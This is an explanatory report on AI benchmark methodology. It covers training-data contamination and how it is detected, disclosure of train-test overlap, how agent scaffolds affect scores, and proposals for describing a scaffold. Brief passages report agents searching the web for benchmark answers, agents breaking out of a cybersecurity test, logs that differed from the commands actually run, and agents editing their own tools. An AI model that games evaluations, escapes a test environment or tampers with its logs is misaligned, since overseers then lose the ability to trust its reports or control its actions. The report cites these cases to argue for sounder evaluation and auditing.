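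Embeddings can find some of what n-grams miss. An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and a program can flag any training problem whose similarity to a benchmark question exceeds a threshold. Xin tested how well this works on sixteen open collections of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, 1.67 million items in all, compared with six benchmarks. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of training problems and benchmark questions without knowing which methods had flagged them. These are the results for the pairs that Xin held back for the final test, with the number of items each method would remove from the full collections:

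| Method | Flagged pairs that were real matches | Real matches found | Items removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text match | 100% | 7% | 82 |
| Exact match or n-gram overlap | 70% | 30% | 1,021 |
| The same, or embedding similarity of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% | 2,720 |
| The same, or embedding similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% | 16,067 |
| Similarity search, then a judge model | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

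Embeddings alone have trouble with mathematics because two problems can share a template but have different answers. A language model that reads both problems can usually tell them apart. NVIDIA uses a similar two-step method in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), where the judge model also distinguishes direct copies from paraphrases, leaked answers and similarity of style. The 98% figures may be too high because Xin could count only matches that the initial search had found.

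The number of removed items means little on its own, as the last column shows. Xin examined 59 items that the broadest method would have removed, and 52 were different problems that should have stayed. A developer who reports removing 16,067 items was therefore not necessarily more careful than one who reports removing 1,314.

### Checks that an outsider can run

Partial-prompt completion checks for memorised questions by testing the model instead of examining its training data. The tester gives the model the first part of a benchmark question and has it continue with the most likely token at each step. A model that reproduces the rest of the question exactly has very probably seen it before.

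In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this test on Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba that is often used in reinforcement learning research. They suspected memorisation because other researchers had reported that even random rewards improved Qwen2.5's mathematics scores. One question in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given this opening, Qwen2.5-7B correctly supplied the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the right answer, 7.

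Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, did so in 3.8%. On a version of LiveMathBench from May 2025, after Qwen2.5 came out, both scored 0%. The most natural explanation is that MATH-500 was in Qwen2.5's training data.

Wu and colleagues also counted correct answers to the truncated problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 72.2% when it saw the full text. They contrast this with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B, but that model solved only 1.6% of the complete problems in the same setup, which weakens the comparison. A version of Llama trained to follow instructions solved 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the truncated ones. Some truncated problems can evidently be guessed, so exact completion is stronger evidence of memorisation.

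Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, to test whether Qwen models are simply good at completing text. Given the first 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-32B restored the ending in 23.1% of cases and a small Llama model in 19.9%. This gap is far smaller than the one on MATH-500. Given the first 80% of each mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-32B correctly answered 60.0% of MATH-500 problems but only 3.3% of those in AIME 2025, a newer competition.

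Partial-prompt completion is good at confirming a leak but poor at ruling one out, because a model trained on a paraphrase may know the answer without knowing the original wording. Later training can also hide a leak. In Wu and colleagues' tests of the newer Qwen3 family, the 14-billion-parameter base model restored 43.6% of the MATH-500 endings, while its post-trained version restored 7.4%. An outsider should therefore test the base model if the developer has released it. The test also works best on raw text. When Wu and colleagues put the truncated problems in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's chat format, correct answers fell from 53.6% to 20.2%. A tester with downloaded weights can leave out the chat format, but a closed model's API may always apply it.

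The test also doesn't show how many points a leak added. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the endings of 20% of the AIME 2024 problems and none of the AIME 2025 problems. Yet when given the complete problems, it solved four of 30 from 2024 and five of 30 from 2025. Recalling a question is clearly not the same as solving it, but 30 problems a year are too few to prove that the leak was harmless.

Other detectors look for statistical signs that a model has seen a text before. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that these detectors become less reliable after a model goes through further reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing detectors did little better than guessing when the leak occurred during reinforcement learning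 itself, and introduced a more accurate method.

The simplest outside check is to use questions written after the training data's cutoff date. Zhang and colleagues recall that OpenAI reported no contamination in GPT-4's results on CodeForces, but an outside tester then found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. This check works on closed models too, but new questions may be harder than old ones, and they stop being new once a later model trains on them. Wu and colleagues avoided the second problem by generating random arithmetic expressions, but this tests little besides arithmetic.

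Testers can instead rewrite old questions, for instance by changing the numbers so that a memorised answer is wrong, which keeps the difficulty roughly constant. However, neither new nor rewritten questions reveal whether a model has practised the format. In the MuSR experiment, accuracy rose just as much on questions the model had never seen. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. If the model improves on one benchmark but not at all on the other, it may have learned the format rather than the skill.

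### The proposal to report train-test overlap

Zhang and colleagues proposed that any developer who reports results on a public benchmark should either release the training data or publish the train-test overlap, meaning how much of the benchmark appears in that data. They let the developer choose how to measure the overlap. They compare publishing it to publishing confidence intervals with statistical estimates. They prefer the term "overlap" to "contamination" because overlap isn't always bad.

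Zhang and colleagues surveyed the main models of 30 developers, with results published before September 2024. Nine met their standard. Four of these had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published overlap figures and explained their method. Three of those five developers, Alibaba, Apple and Writer, supplied the necessary details only after Zhang and colleagues asked. OpenAI reported overlap for only six of the eight public benchmarks it used for GPT-4, and Alibaba for only eight of the 14 it used for Qwen2. Most of the models surveyed are now obsolete, but reporting overlap has not become standard. In 2026, none of the 41 entries in *What Carries Forward?* met its stricter criterion for overlap.

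Zhang and colleagues also tried to introduce a common procedure for developers who want to keep their training data private. The developer runs a public script on its data and sends the overlap for each test question to a third party, which calculates and publishes the totals. The company Writer ran the script and found some overlap on 13 of 27 test sets. Meta and Cohere were also interested, but few developers adopted the procedure. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of incentives.

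### The minimum useful disclosure

The evidence on leaks and detection suggests six things that a developer should report, none of which requires releasing the data:

| What to report | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Named sources for each stage of training | See whether the model trained on material that a benchmark also draws on, such as a contest archive |
| The proportion of data from each source | Judge how much practice the model had in the benchmark's subject |
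| The cutoff date for each stage | Pick test questions that are too new to have leaked |
| Synthetic and distilled data, with the model that wrote it and the problems it started from | Trace indirect leaks |
| The decontamination method, its threshold, and the training stages and benchmarks it covered | Work out which kinds of duplicates could remain |
| Overlap for each benchmark, with a list of the affected questions | Recalculate the score without them |

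Developers should report the overlap between training data and a benchmark as a share of the benchmark, not of the training data. The K2 Team writes that contamination is rare in all of its data, but a hundred leaked questions would be a negligible part of several trillion tokens and still a fifth of a 500-question benchmark. The team is more informative when it explains its method, names paraphrases and translations as things the search would miss, and states that the removal covered the 18 benchmarks in its results.

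Some open projects already keep more detailed records. The pipeline in *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical language models, logs every training example it removes and the benchmark question the example matched. It also counts the removals for each pair of training set and benchmark.

### Can anyone check a decontamination statement without the data?

A sceptic could object that, without the data, nobody can verify a developer's claim to have removed all benchmark questions. The ZebraLogic leak supports this objection. The Olmo team had made a serious effort at decontamination, but about half of the benchmark was still in its reinforcement learning data. Outsiders discovered this only because the data was public. If the same thing happened in a model with private data, the score could stand unchallenged for years. Developers who publish their data also risk looking worse than those who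 don't, and Spiesberger and colleagues warn readers against assuming that Olmo is unusually contaminated.

Outsiders can sometimes disprove a developer's statement about training data even when they could not confirm it. If a developer claimed to have removed MATH-500 from its training data, and its base model then completed half of the problems word for word, few people would believe the claim. A specific statement is easier to disprove than a general one, and it is also informative if true. For example, a reader who learns that a developer removed only 8-gram matches knows that paraphrases may remain.

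A list of affected questions is especially useful for an open-weight model, because anyone with the hardware can rerun the model on the rest. If Heron Labs listed its 100 leaked questions, an outsider could test Heron-30B on the other 400 and find that it scores 60%. If the company listed only 50, a partial-prompt test might expose some of the 50 it left out. Such a test gives weaker evidence when it finds nothing, so readers must still partly trust that the list is complete, unless the developer lets an independent auditor search the data.

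## How much of a score comes from the scaffold?

An agent's score also depends on the scaffold, the software around the model. Two testers could run the same weights on the same tasks, with the same temperature and number of attempts, and still get different results because their scaffolds give the model different information and tools. Researchers disagree about the size of this effect. In one 2026 experiment, changing the scaffold mattered far more than changing the model. In another, changing the scaffold made almost no difference to the scores of two of the three models tested.

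### Where the scaffold acts in a coding task

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the software around a model into six parts, which handle observations, context, control, actions, stored state and verification. If Heron-30B had to repair a calendar program that crashes on 29 February, all six could affect the repair.

The scaffold first builds the context, the text that the model receives. This might be only the bug report and a list of tools, or it might include a map of the program's files. After 30 commands, the record of earlier steps may be too long to keep in full, so the scaffold shortens it. If it drops the line that located the faulty function, Heron-30B has to search for the function again.

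Scaffolds also differ in the tools they offer. mini-swe-agent, a very small scaffold, gives the model only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. To use a tool, Heron-30B writes a request in a fixed format, which the scaffold turns into a command. If the model leaves out a bracket, one scaffold may correct the mistake and another may end the attempt. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found this difference within a single customer-service benchmark, τ-bench, where one scaffold ends the task after a malformed request and another tolerates the same error.

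Heron-30B now edits the function and runs the program's tests, but the command times out. The scaffold may retry the command, show the model the raw error message, or explain the error. By default, mini-swe-agent stops any command after 30 seconds, so the model must run a slow test suite in the background.

Some scaffolds check the work before accepting it, for example by making the model rerun the tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that ran a test after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task. The comparison controlled for scaffold, programming language and run length, but agents may also be more likely to reach a final test on easier tasks.

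The last choice is when to stop a run and how to grade unfinished work. In Dan and colleagues' main results, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the 50-minute limit on 78 of 642 tasks. The testers graded whatever repair existed then, and 65 of the 78 passed. Counting every unfinished run as a failure would have lowered the model's score from 94.9% to about 85%.

### An experiment with three models and three scaffolds

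In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much the scaffold matters compared with the model. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1, each with three scaffolds. They ran each of the nine combinations twice on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with at most 50 steps per task. According to the benchmark's difficulty labels, 91 of the tasks would take a programmer less than an hour.

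The minimal scaffold kept every earlier step in the context, described all the tools at length, passed on raw error messages and did not retry a failed tool. The improved scaffold summarised older steps and retrieved the five most relevant ones. It also offered fewer tools with shorter descriptions, and made up to three attempts when a tool failed. The full scaffold kept these changes and also made the model check itself at every step, looked for repeated actions and contradictions, validated the final output, and could return to an earlier state when something went wrong.

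The grid shows the average percentage of tasks solved in the two runs, with the variances in squared percentage points:

| Scaffold | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Model variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| Scaffold variance | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

Scaffold variance measures how far one model's scores spread when only the scaffold changes. It is the average squared distance of the three scores from their mean. GPT-5.4 has a mean of 59.0, so its scaffold variance is:

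[(55.0 − 59.0)² + (58.5 − 59.0)² + (63.5 − 59.0)²] ÷ 3 = 12.17

Model variance is the same calculation along a row, where the scaffold stays fixed and the model changes. The improved scaffold has a mean of 58.0:

[(56.5 − 58.0)² + (58.5 − 58.0)² + (59.0 − 58.0)²] ÷ 3 = 1.17

Zhang, Xu and colleagues then average each kind of variance and divide one by the other:

average scaffold variance = (29.56 + 12.17 + 13.72) ÷ 3 = 18.48

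average model variance = (1.72 + 1.17 + 4.22) ÷ 3 = 2.37

18.48 ÷ 2.37 = 7.8

Squaring makes the contrast look larger. The square roots of the two averages are 4.3 and 1.5 percentage points, so the scores spread 2.8 times as far across scaffolds as across models. Moving from the minimal to the full scaffold added 8.5 to 13 points to each model's score, while the best and worst models under any one scaffold were 2.5 to 5 points apart.

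The logs give a plausible explanation for the gains. With the minimal scaffold, agents often found a reasonable repair but ran out of steps, lost track of what they had learned or broke something else. The improved scaffold reduced these failures and used about 36% fewer tokens overall. The full scaffold caught edits that had not worked and test commands that had tested nothing.

### How far the ratio can be trusted

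The ratio depends heavily on which models and scaffolds are in the grid. Zhang, Xu and colleagues deliberately chose models with nearly equal scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6) and designed scaffolds that differed in many ways at once. Both choices tend to raise the ratio. If they had added a fourth model that scored 10 points below the average of the other three with every scaffold, the average model variance would have risen to about 20.5 and the ratio would have fallen to about 0.9. Removing the minimal scaffold from the original grid gives a ratio of about 3.3.

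They do not present 7.8 as a universal figure, and they restrict their thesis to long tasks and models of similar ability. This is reasonable, since readers most often need help choosing between models that are close. But part of the result then follows from the selection, because models chosen for similar scores will usually differ little.

The gaps between models are also small for a test of 100 tasks. If two agents disagree on 20 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 4.4 points. The largest gap between models, 5 points, is only slightly more than one standard error, while the gains from the minimal to the full scaffold are about two to three. All three models improved at each step, so the scaffold effect is unlikely to be chance. The model variance could be mostly chance, and dividing by such a small, uncertain number makes the ratio unstable. The two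 runs separately gave ratios of 8.7 and 6.8, but both used the same 100 tasks, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the ratio would change with other tasks.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also report that the scaffold often changed which model came out ahead. The order of the two models reversed in six of nine comparisons (three pairs of models, each compared across three pairs of scaffolds). For example, GPT-5.4 beat GLM-5.1 with the minimal scaffold but lost to it with the full one.

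Chance might well produce six reversals in nine comparisons. If each scaffold ranked the models at random, there would be 4.5 reversals on average, and six would occur 47% of the time. Six is also the maximum. A pair of models has only two possible orders, so at least two of the three scaffolds must agree on it, and each pair can contribute no more than two reversals. Two of the six reversals depend on Kimi K2.6's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 with the improved scaffold, which amounts to one extra solved task in two runs. The experiment shows that these scaffolds changed the scores, but it is weak evidence that they changed the ranking.

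### Large gaps can leave a ranking unchanged

Results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project that runs many models on nine benchmarks, show much larger scaffold effects. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent, a scaffold made for this kind of task, and 34% with HAL's general-purpose scaffold. The same switch lowered GPT-5's score from 46% to 12% and OpenAI's o4-mini's by nearly 48 points.

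Switching from a specialised scaffold to a general one is a bigger change than most developers would consider for a coding benchmark, so these gaps probably overstate the usual effect. A change of scaffold can also shift scores without changing the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both lost 34 points, so Claude led by 22 points with either scaffold. A reader using results from the wrong scaffold would badly misjudge how many bugs the agent would repair, but would still reach the same conclusion about which of these two models was better.

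A scaffold changes how models rank only if some models gain more from it than others do. Statisticians call this unequal gain an interaction. *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, a 2026 study by Hardy, Azam and colleagues, estimates the size of the interaction from 29,923 task attempts on HAL by 54 models with 13 scaffolds, counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model. It uses generalizability theory, which splits differences between scores into parts that come from the model, the scaffold, the task and their interactions.

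Its measure of agreement between scaffolds, called inter-scaffold reliability, is close to 1 if two scaffolds would compare the models in the same way and close to 0 if the results with one are no guide to the results with the other. With a very large number of tasks, the formula reduces to:

agreement = model variance ÷ (model variance + interaction variance)

Here, model variance covers only differences between models that persist across scaffolds. If it equals the interaction variance, agreement is 0.5. Estimated agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce results from scientific papers. The scaffold's effect on model rankings therefore seems to vary greatly by benchmark.

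However, the estimates are rough. The 95% intervals run from 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard, largely because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The data for the 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified are even thinner, since only two of the 24 models with results in this dataset had run with both scaffolds.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks models, averaging over scaffolds, and how reliably it ranks agents, meaning specific combinations of model and scaffold. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for models and from 0.935 to 0.994 for agents. A benchmark that ranks agents reliably can therefore still be poor evidence of which model is better.

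More tasks would do little to close this gap. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking would still be at most:

model variance ÷ (model variance + interaction variance ÷ number of scaffolds)

If the two variances are equal, this limit is 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.91 with ten. On Online-Mind2Web, adding unlimited tasks would raise the estimated reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. A developer who wants to support a claim about the model would learn more by testing it with another scaffold than by adding a thousand tasks.

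Across all nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues could not tell whether models or scaffolds had more effect on overall performance. However, they found an 84% probability that success on individual tasks depended more on the scaffold than on the model. A model can therefore get the same total score with two different scaffolds but solve different tasks with each.

### A small test and its noise

On τ-bench, an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models with the benchmark's four scaffolds on the same 15 retail tasks. These are the numbers of tasks solved:

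| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o tied for first place when it used the Act scaffold and came last when it used ReAct. Its best and worst results were four tasks apart, or 26.7 percentage points. To see how much of this could be chance, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the tool-calling scaffold without changing anything. It solved 13 tasks instead of 11, a difference of 13.3 points. This noise was half as large as the biggest scaffold effect, and no model's best and worst scaffolds differed significantly.

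The scaffold accounted for 2.9% of the variation in results and the model for 0.8%. Most of the rest came from differences between tasks. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues rightly treat these figures as estimates for this small sample only. ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models, which is the most convincing pattern in the results. The changes in rank could easily be noise.

In the repeated cell, two of the 15 results changed between runs. If SWE-bench results changed as often, two runs of 100 tasks would typically differ by about three points. In Zhang, Xu and colleagues' SWE-bench grid, no pair of runs differed by more than one point. Results on coding tasks may vary less, but a third run would have been a useful check.

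A few-shot scaffold can also leak answers to a model whose training data is clean, because it shows the model worked examples. The HAL team found that the examples in τ-bench's few-shot scaffold for airline tasks overlapped with the test set.

### When the scaffold changes the cost more than the score

Dan and colleagues reached a very different result in October 2026 with a corrected version of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. They ran three open-weight models at their highest thinking setting on all 642 tasks, with three scaffolds. The table shows the percentage solved, followed by the number solved out of the 51 tasks in the benchmark's Hard section:

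| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) |

The scaffold hardly affected the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Of their six paired comparisons, only Kimi K3's 1.7-point gap between Pi and OpenCode was statistically significant, and one significant result in six could easily be chance. Inkling, however, scored 5.8 points lower with Pi than with mini-swe-agent and 7.5 points lower than with OpenCode, differences far too large to be chance on 642 tasks.

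Dan and colleagues conclude that the scaffold affects cost more than accuracy, but their results vary by model. Kimi K3 scored 1.5 points higher with mini-swe-agent than with Pi, but used twice as many tokens per solved task (2.6 million versus 1.3 million). GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million tokens per solved task with every scaffold, and its score also changed little. The scaffold clearly affected Inkling's accuracy.

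Some failures came from mismatched software versions, not from the model's ability. Pi and OpenCode led agents to use a version of Node (a program that runs JavaScript) that differed from the grader's. In 13 attempts, an agent rebuilt part of the software with the wrong version, the grader crashed, and the attempt counted as a failure.

Repeating the variance calculation from the SWE-bench experiment on these scores gives an average scaffold variance of 3.7 and an average model variance of 16.8. The ratio of scaffold to model variance is 0.22, compared with 7.8 in the SWE-bench experiment. Most of the model variance comes from Inkling, the weakest of the three models. With only GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 included, the ratio is about 0.8, and both variances are below one squared percentage point.

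### What could reconcile the results

The choice of models and scaffolds explains part of the disagreement. The ratio is high in a grid with three closely matched models and a deliberately bare scaffold, and low in one with a weaker model and three working products. Both calculations can be correct, but each describes only the models and scaffolds in its grid, so we can't conclude from any such ratio whether the scaffold matters more than the model in general.

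Task difficulty is another likely reason. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved more than 95% of SWE-Bench Pro V2 with every scaffold, so even an excellent scaffold could add only a few points. Scores in the SWE-bench experiment ranged from 52% to 65.5%, which left much more room for improvement. Results on the Hard section of SWE-Bench Pro V2 partly support this explanation. The gap between Inkling's best and worst scaffolds grew from 7.5 to 22 points on that section, and Kimi K3's grew from 1.7 to 8, but GLM-5.3's stayed small. These figures are uncertain because the section has only 51 tasks.

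The limits on each attempt may matter even more. Zhang, Xu and colleagues stopped every agent after 50 steps, so an agent that wasted 20 steps on repeated searches might run out of steps before finishing the repair. Dan and colleagues set no step limit and allowed 50 minutes, so an agent could waste the same 20 steps and still finish, using more tokens. An inefficient scaffold would thus score lower under a tight limit than under a generous one. An experiment that varied the scaffold and the step limit together could test this explanation.

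Newer models may also need less help from the scaffold. The later test used successors to two of the earlier test's models, and the very simple mini-swe-agent did about as well with them as OpenCode. Zhang, Xu and colleagues reject the idea that better models will make scaffolds unimportant. They point out that as Anthropic's models improved, the company redesigned parts of Claude Code, its coding scaffold, rather than removing them. This suggests that Anthropic still finds a scaffold useful, but it doesn't show how many points the scaffold adds.

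The kind of task probably matters too. For a coding task, a command line gives the model access to nearly everything it needs. In web browsing, the scaffold must turn a page into text or images the model can use, and some models may work better with one form than the other. This could explain the low agreement between scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web, although that estimate comes from only two scaffolds.

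### When to credit the model and when to credit the agent

A score is evidence about a model only if the model did the work the benchmark is supposed to measure. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues give an extreme example from their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the records itself. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5, but a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

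They then compared seven models on one of the tasks. With the original scaffold, all seven submitted identical data, so the score reflected the scaffold and not the model. With a scaffold that left the work to the models, four still got every record right in all five runs, while GPT-4o averaged 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 and two other models scored 0.

However, leaving more work to the model does not isolate its ability. In a related test, Llama-3.3-70B collected most of the records when the scaffold handled the writing, but submitted an empty file when it had to copy them out itself. It scored zero because it had trouble with copying and submitting, which a normal product would handle in software. Every agent test needs some scaffold, so its designers must decide which parts of the work should count as the model's skill.

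Testers can compare models by running them all with the same scaffold. The comparison is fair for that scaffold, but it may favour the model the scaffold was designed for. Running each model with several scaffolds is a stronger test. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept both methods, provided that testers publish a "Harness Card" describing the scaffold. They set a minimum of two models and two scaffolds for separating the model's effect on the score from the scaffold's.

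Suppose Heron-30B scores 62% with its developer's scaffold, and a rival scores 65% with its own. A tester swaps the scaffolds, and Heron-30B scores 66% while the rival scores 61%. Leaving chance aside, Heron-30B is one point ahead with either scaffold, and the rival's scaffold adds four points to both models. The rival's published three-point lead therefore came from its scaffold. If each model had done best with its own scaffold, neither would be better in general, and the tester could only say which combination of model and scaffold was better.

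A company can rely on the agent's score if it plans to use the same scaffold and budget as the benchmark, but a company that downloads the weights to use in its own software needs evidence that the model also does well with other scaffolds.

Dan and colleagues label each entry in their main results with the model, its reasoning effort and the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9% of the tasks using OpenAI's Codex, and Kimi K3 solved 97.5% using mini-swe-agent. In the separate scaffold test, Kimi K3 scored 97.7% with OpenCode but 96.0% with Pi, which is lower than GPT-6 Astra's score. These gaps are small enough to be chance, so the results do not show which model is better. Even perfectly precise scores would not show that unless both models ran with the same scaffolds.

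The same caution applies to Kimi K3.1 Pro's reported 7.5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If the two models ran with different scaffolds, a scaffold effect as large as the one in Zhang, Xu and colleagues' grid could explain the whole lead, but one as small as Kimi K3's on SWE-Bench Pro V2 could explain at most part of it.

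## What should a scaffold disclosure contain?

Readers who suspect that the scaffold explains part of a score need a description of the scaffold, but a release may give little more than its name. Two proposals from May 2026 set out what a fuller description should contain. One covers the scaffold in more detail, but only the other includes what the test cost and why tasks failed.

### The Harness Card

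Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who ran the coding experiment with three models and three scaffolds, want every agent score to come with a Harness Card. The card divides the scaffold into seven layers. This table gives the minimum fields for each layer and the entry for the full scaffold in their experiment:

| Layer | What the card must state | Entry for the full scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs and how it is isolated, file and network access, time limits per task and step, maximum steps, how grading starts | Docker container; 50 steps; 120 seconds per step |
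| Tools | Tool list, style of the descriptions, how the scaffold selects tools, error format, which errors it retries, which tools the model can see | Task-relevant tools; short descriptions; structured errors |
| Context | Maximum length, ordering, summarising, retrieval, lasting memory, caching | 32,000 tokens; summaries of old steps; retrieval of the five most relevant |
| Scheduling | Agent loop, stopping rule, retries, escalation, delegation, return to earlier states | Up to three attempts; return to one of the last three checkpoints |
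| Observability | Logs, traces and checkpoints, and whether anyone can audit failures later | Full logs; last ten checkpoints |
| Verification | Reading and validation of outputs, self-checks, test runs, anomaly detection, final check of the repair | Self-checks; full output validation; anomaly detection |
| Governance | Permissions, allowed and forbidden actions, limits on side effects, handling of secrets, human approval | Mainly a list of permitted tools |

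The stopping rule matters more than it appears to, because it affects how much of the available time an agent uses. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) gave agents 24 hours for each of 75 machine-learning competitions. Two general-purpose scaffolds tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes. A third scaffold, AIDE, kept prompting the model to improve its entry until time ran out or it reached a cap on the number of solutions.

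Network access can let an agent look up the answer instead of working it out. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found agents searching Hugging Face for the benchmark. Zhang, Xu and colleagues list network access as a minimum field but don't state it in their own filled-in card.

Logs are good evidence only if the agent cannot tamper with them. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites an investigation of OpenAI agents that broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026. In about 7% of the transcripts examined, some recorded commands differed from the ones that ran. Gertler and colleagues therefore want logs stored where the agent cannot write. They also propose recording the scaffold's configuration at the start and end of each run, along with any important changes in between, because some agents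 can edit their own tools and instructions.

The Harness Card has no field for the scaffold's name and version, or for the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every task. It also has no field for the cost of the run or the number of tasks that failed for each reason.

### The five-field schema

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) fill most of these gaps in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*. They had found two reports that used different scaffolds and gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. After an afternoon of reading, they still did not know which score to cite.

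They wrote a schema with five fields and used it to audit eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older, static ones. A field scored 0 if the information was absent, 0.5 if it was partial and 1 if it was complete. These are the average scores:

| Field | What to report | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset, number of tasks, grader version | 0.56 | 1.00 |
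| Scaffold specification | Name and version, system prompt or its hash, tools, stopping rule, environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, inference engine, sampling, seed, attempts per task, run date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Input and output tokens, tool calls, time, dollars at a stated rate | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | Number of tasks for each kind of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
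| **Mean of the papers' scores** | | **0.38** | **0.66** |

None of the eight agent papers scored full marks for the scaffold, mainly because none identified its environment exactly. Agents usually work inside a container, a packaged set of files that includes the operating system, programming languages and libraries. A paper may identify the container image by a tag, such as "osworld-env:latest", but the publisher can move the tag to a different image. A digest is a long code calculated from the image's contents, and it changes if any file changes, so two testers who use the same digest have the same image.

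A disclosure needs a digest even if it includes a build recipe, because building from the same recipe next year may install newer software. Such differences can affect scores, as mismatched Node versions did in the SWE-Bench Pro V2 test. A digest only identifies the image, so the publisher must also keep the image available. The digest also doesn't pin anything outside the container, such as a live website.

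### How far the audit can be trusted

At least two of the eight agent papers disclosed inference cost, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi report that none did. Chan and colleagues state that OpenAI's o1-preview used an average of 127.5 million input tokens and 15.0 million output tokens for one pass through MLE-bench. The paper's web version failed to load, so the auditor scored it from the abstract and the code repository's front page and missed these figures. *GAIA* (2023), which introduced a test of general assistants, gives average minutes per answer, which counts because the audit's rules accept time as a cost disclosure. Correcting both scores raises the agent mean to 0.43.

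The audit was also more lenient towards one static benchmark, MBPP, which received full marks for cost because its paper reported training computation. The SWE-bench paper also reported training computation, but received zero because it gave no inference cost. By that standard, MBPP would score zero too, and the static mean would fall to 0.59. With all three corrections, the gap between the groups shrinks from 0.28 to 0.17.

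By Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own figures, the scaffold field raises the agent mean, which would be about 0.36 without it. They suggest that the field lowers the mean, but the gap comes from benchmark identity, cost and failure reporting.

A single auditor scored each paper in one pass. Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that a second auditor could reasonably change two or three scores, but three half-point changes would move the agent mean by only about 0.04. A bigger limitation is that all twelve papers introduced benchmarks, so the audit doesn't measure how well developers describe their scaffolds when they release a model.

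### Cost and failure counts need definitions

Cost can be decisive when scores are close. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, Kapoor and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-5, which scored 30%. But cost figures are hard to compare unless testers say what they counted.

Cached tokens are a common source of confusion. These are input tokens the server has already processed and usually charges less to read again. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares two scaffolds that used similar amounts of ordinary input and output with the open-weight GLM 5.2. One cost $12.12 per run and the other $1.95. The more expensive scaffold kept resending a single growing conversation, so it read roughly ten times as many cached tokens.

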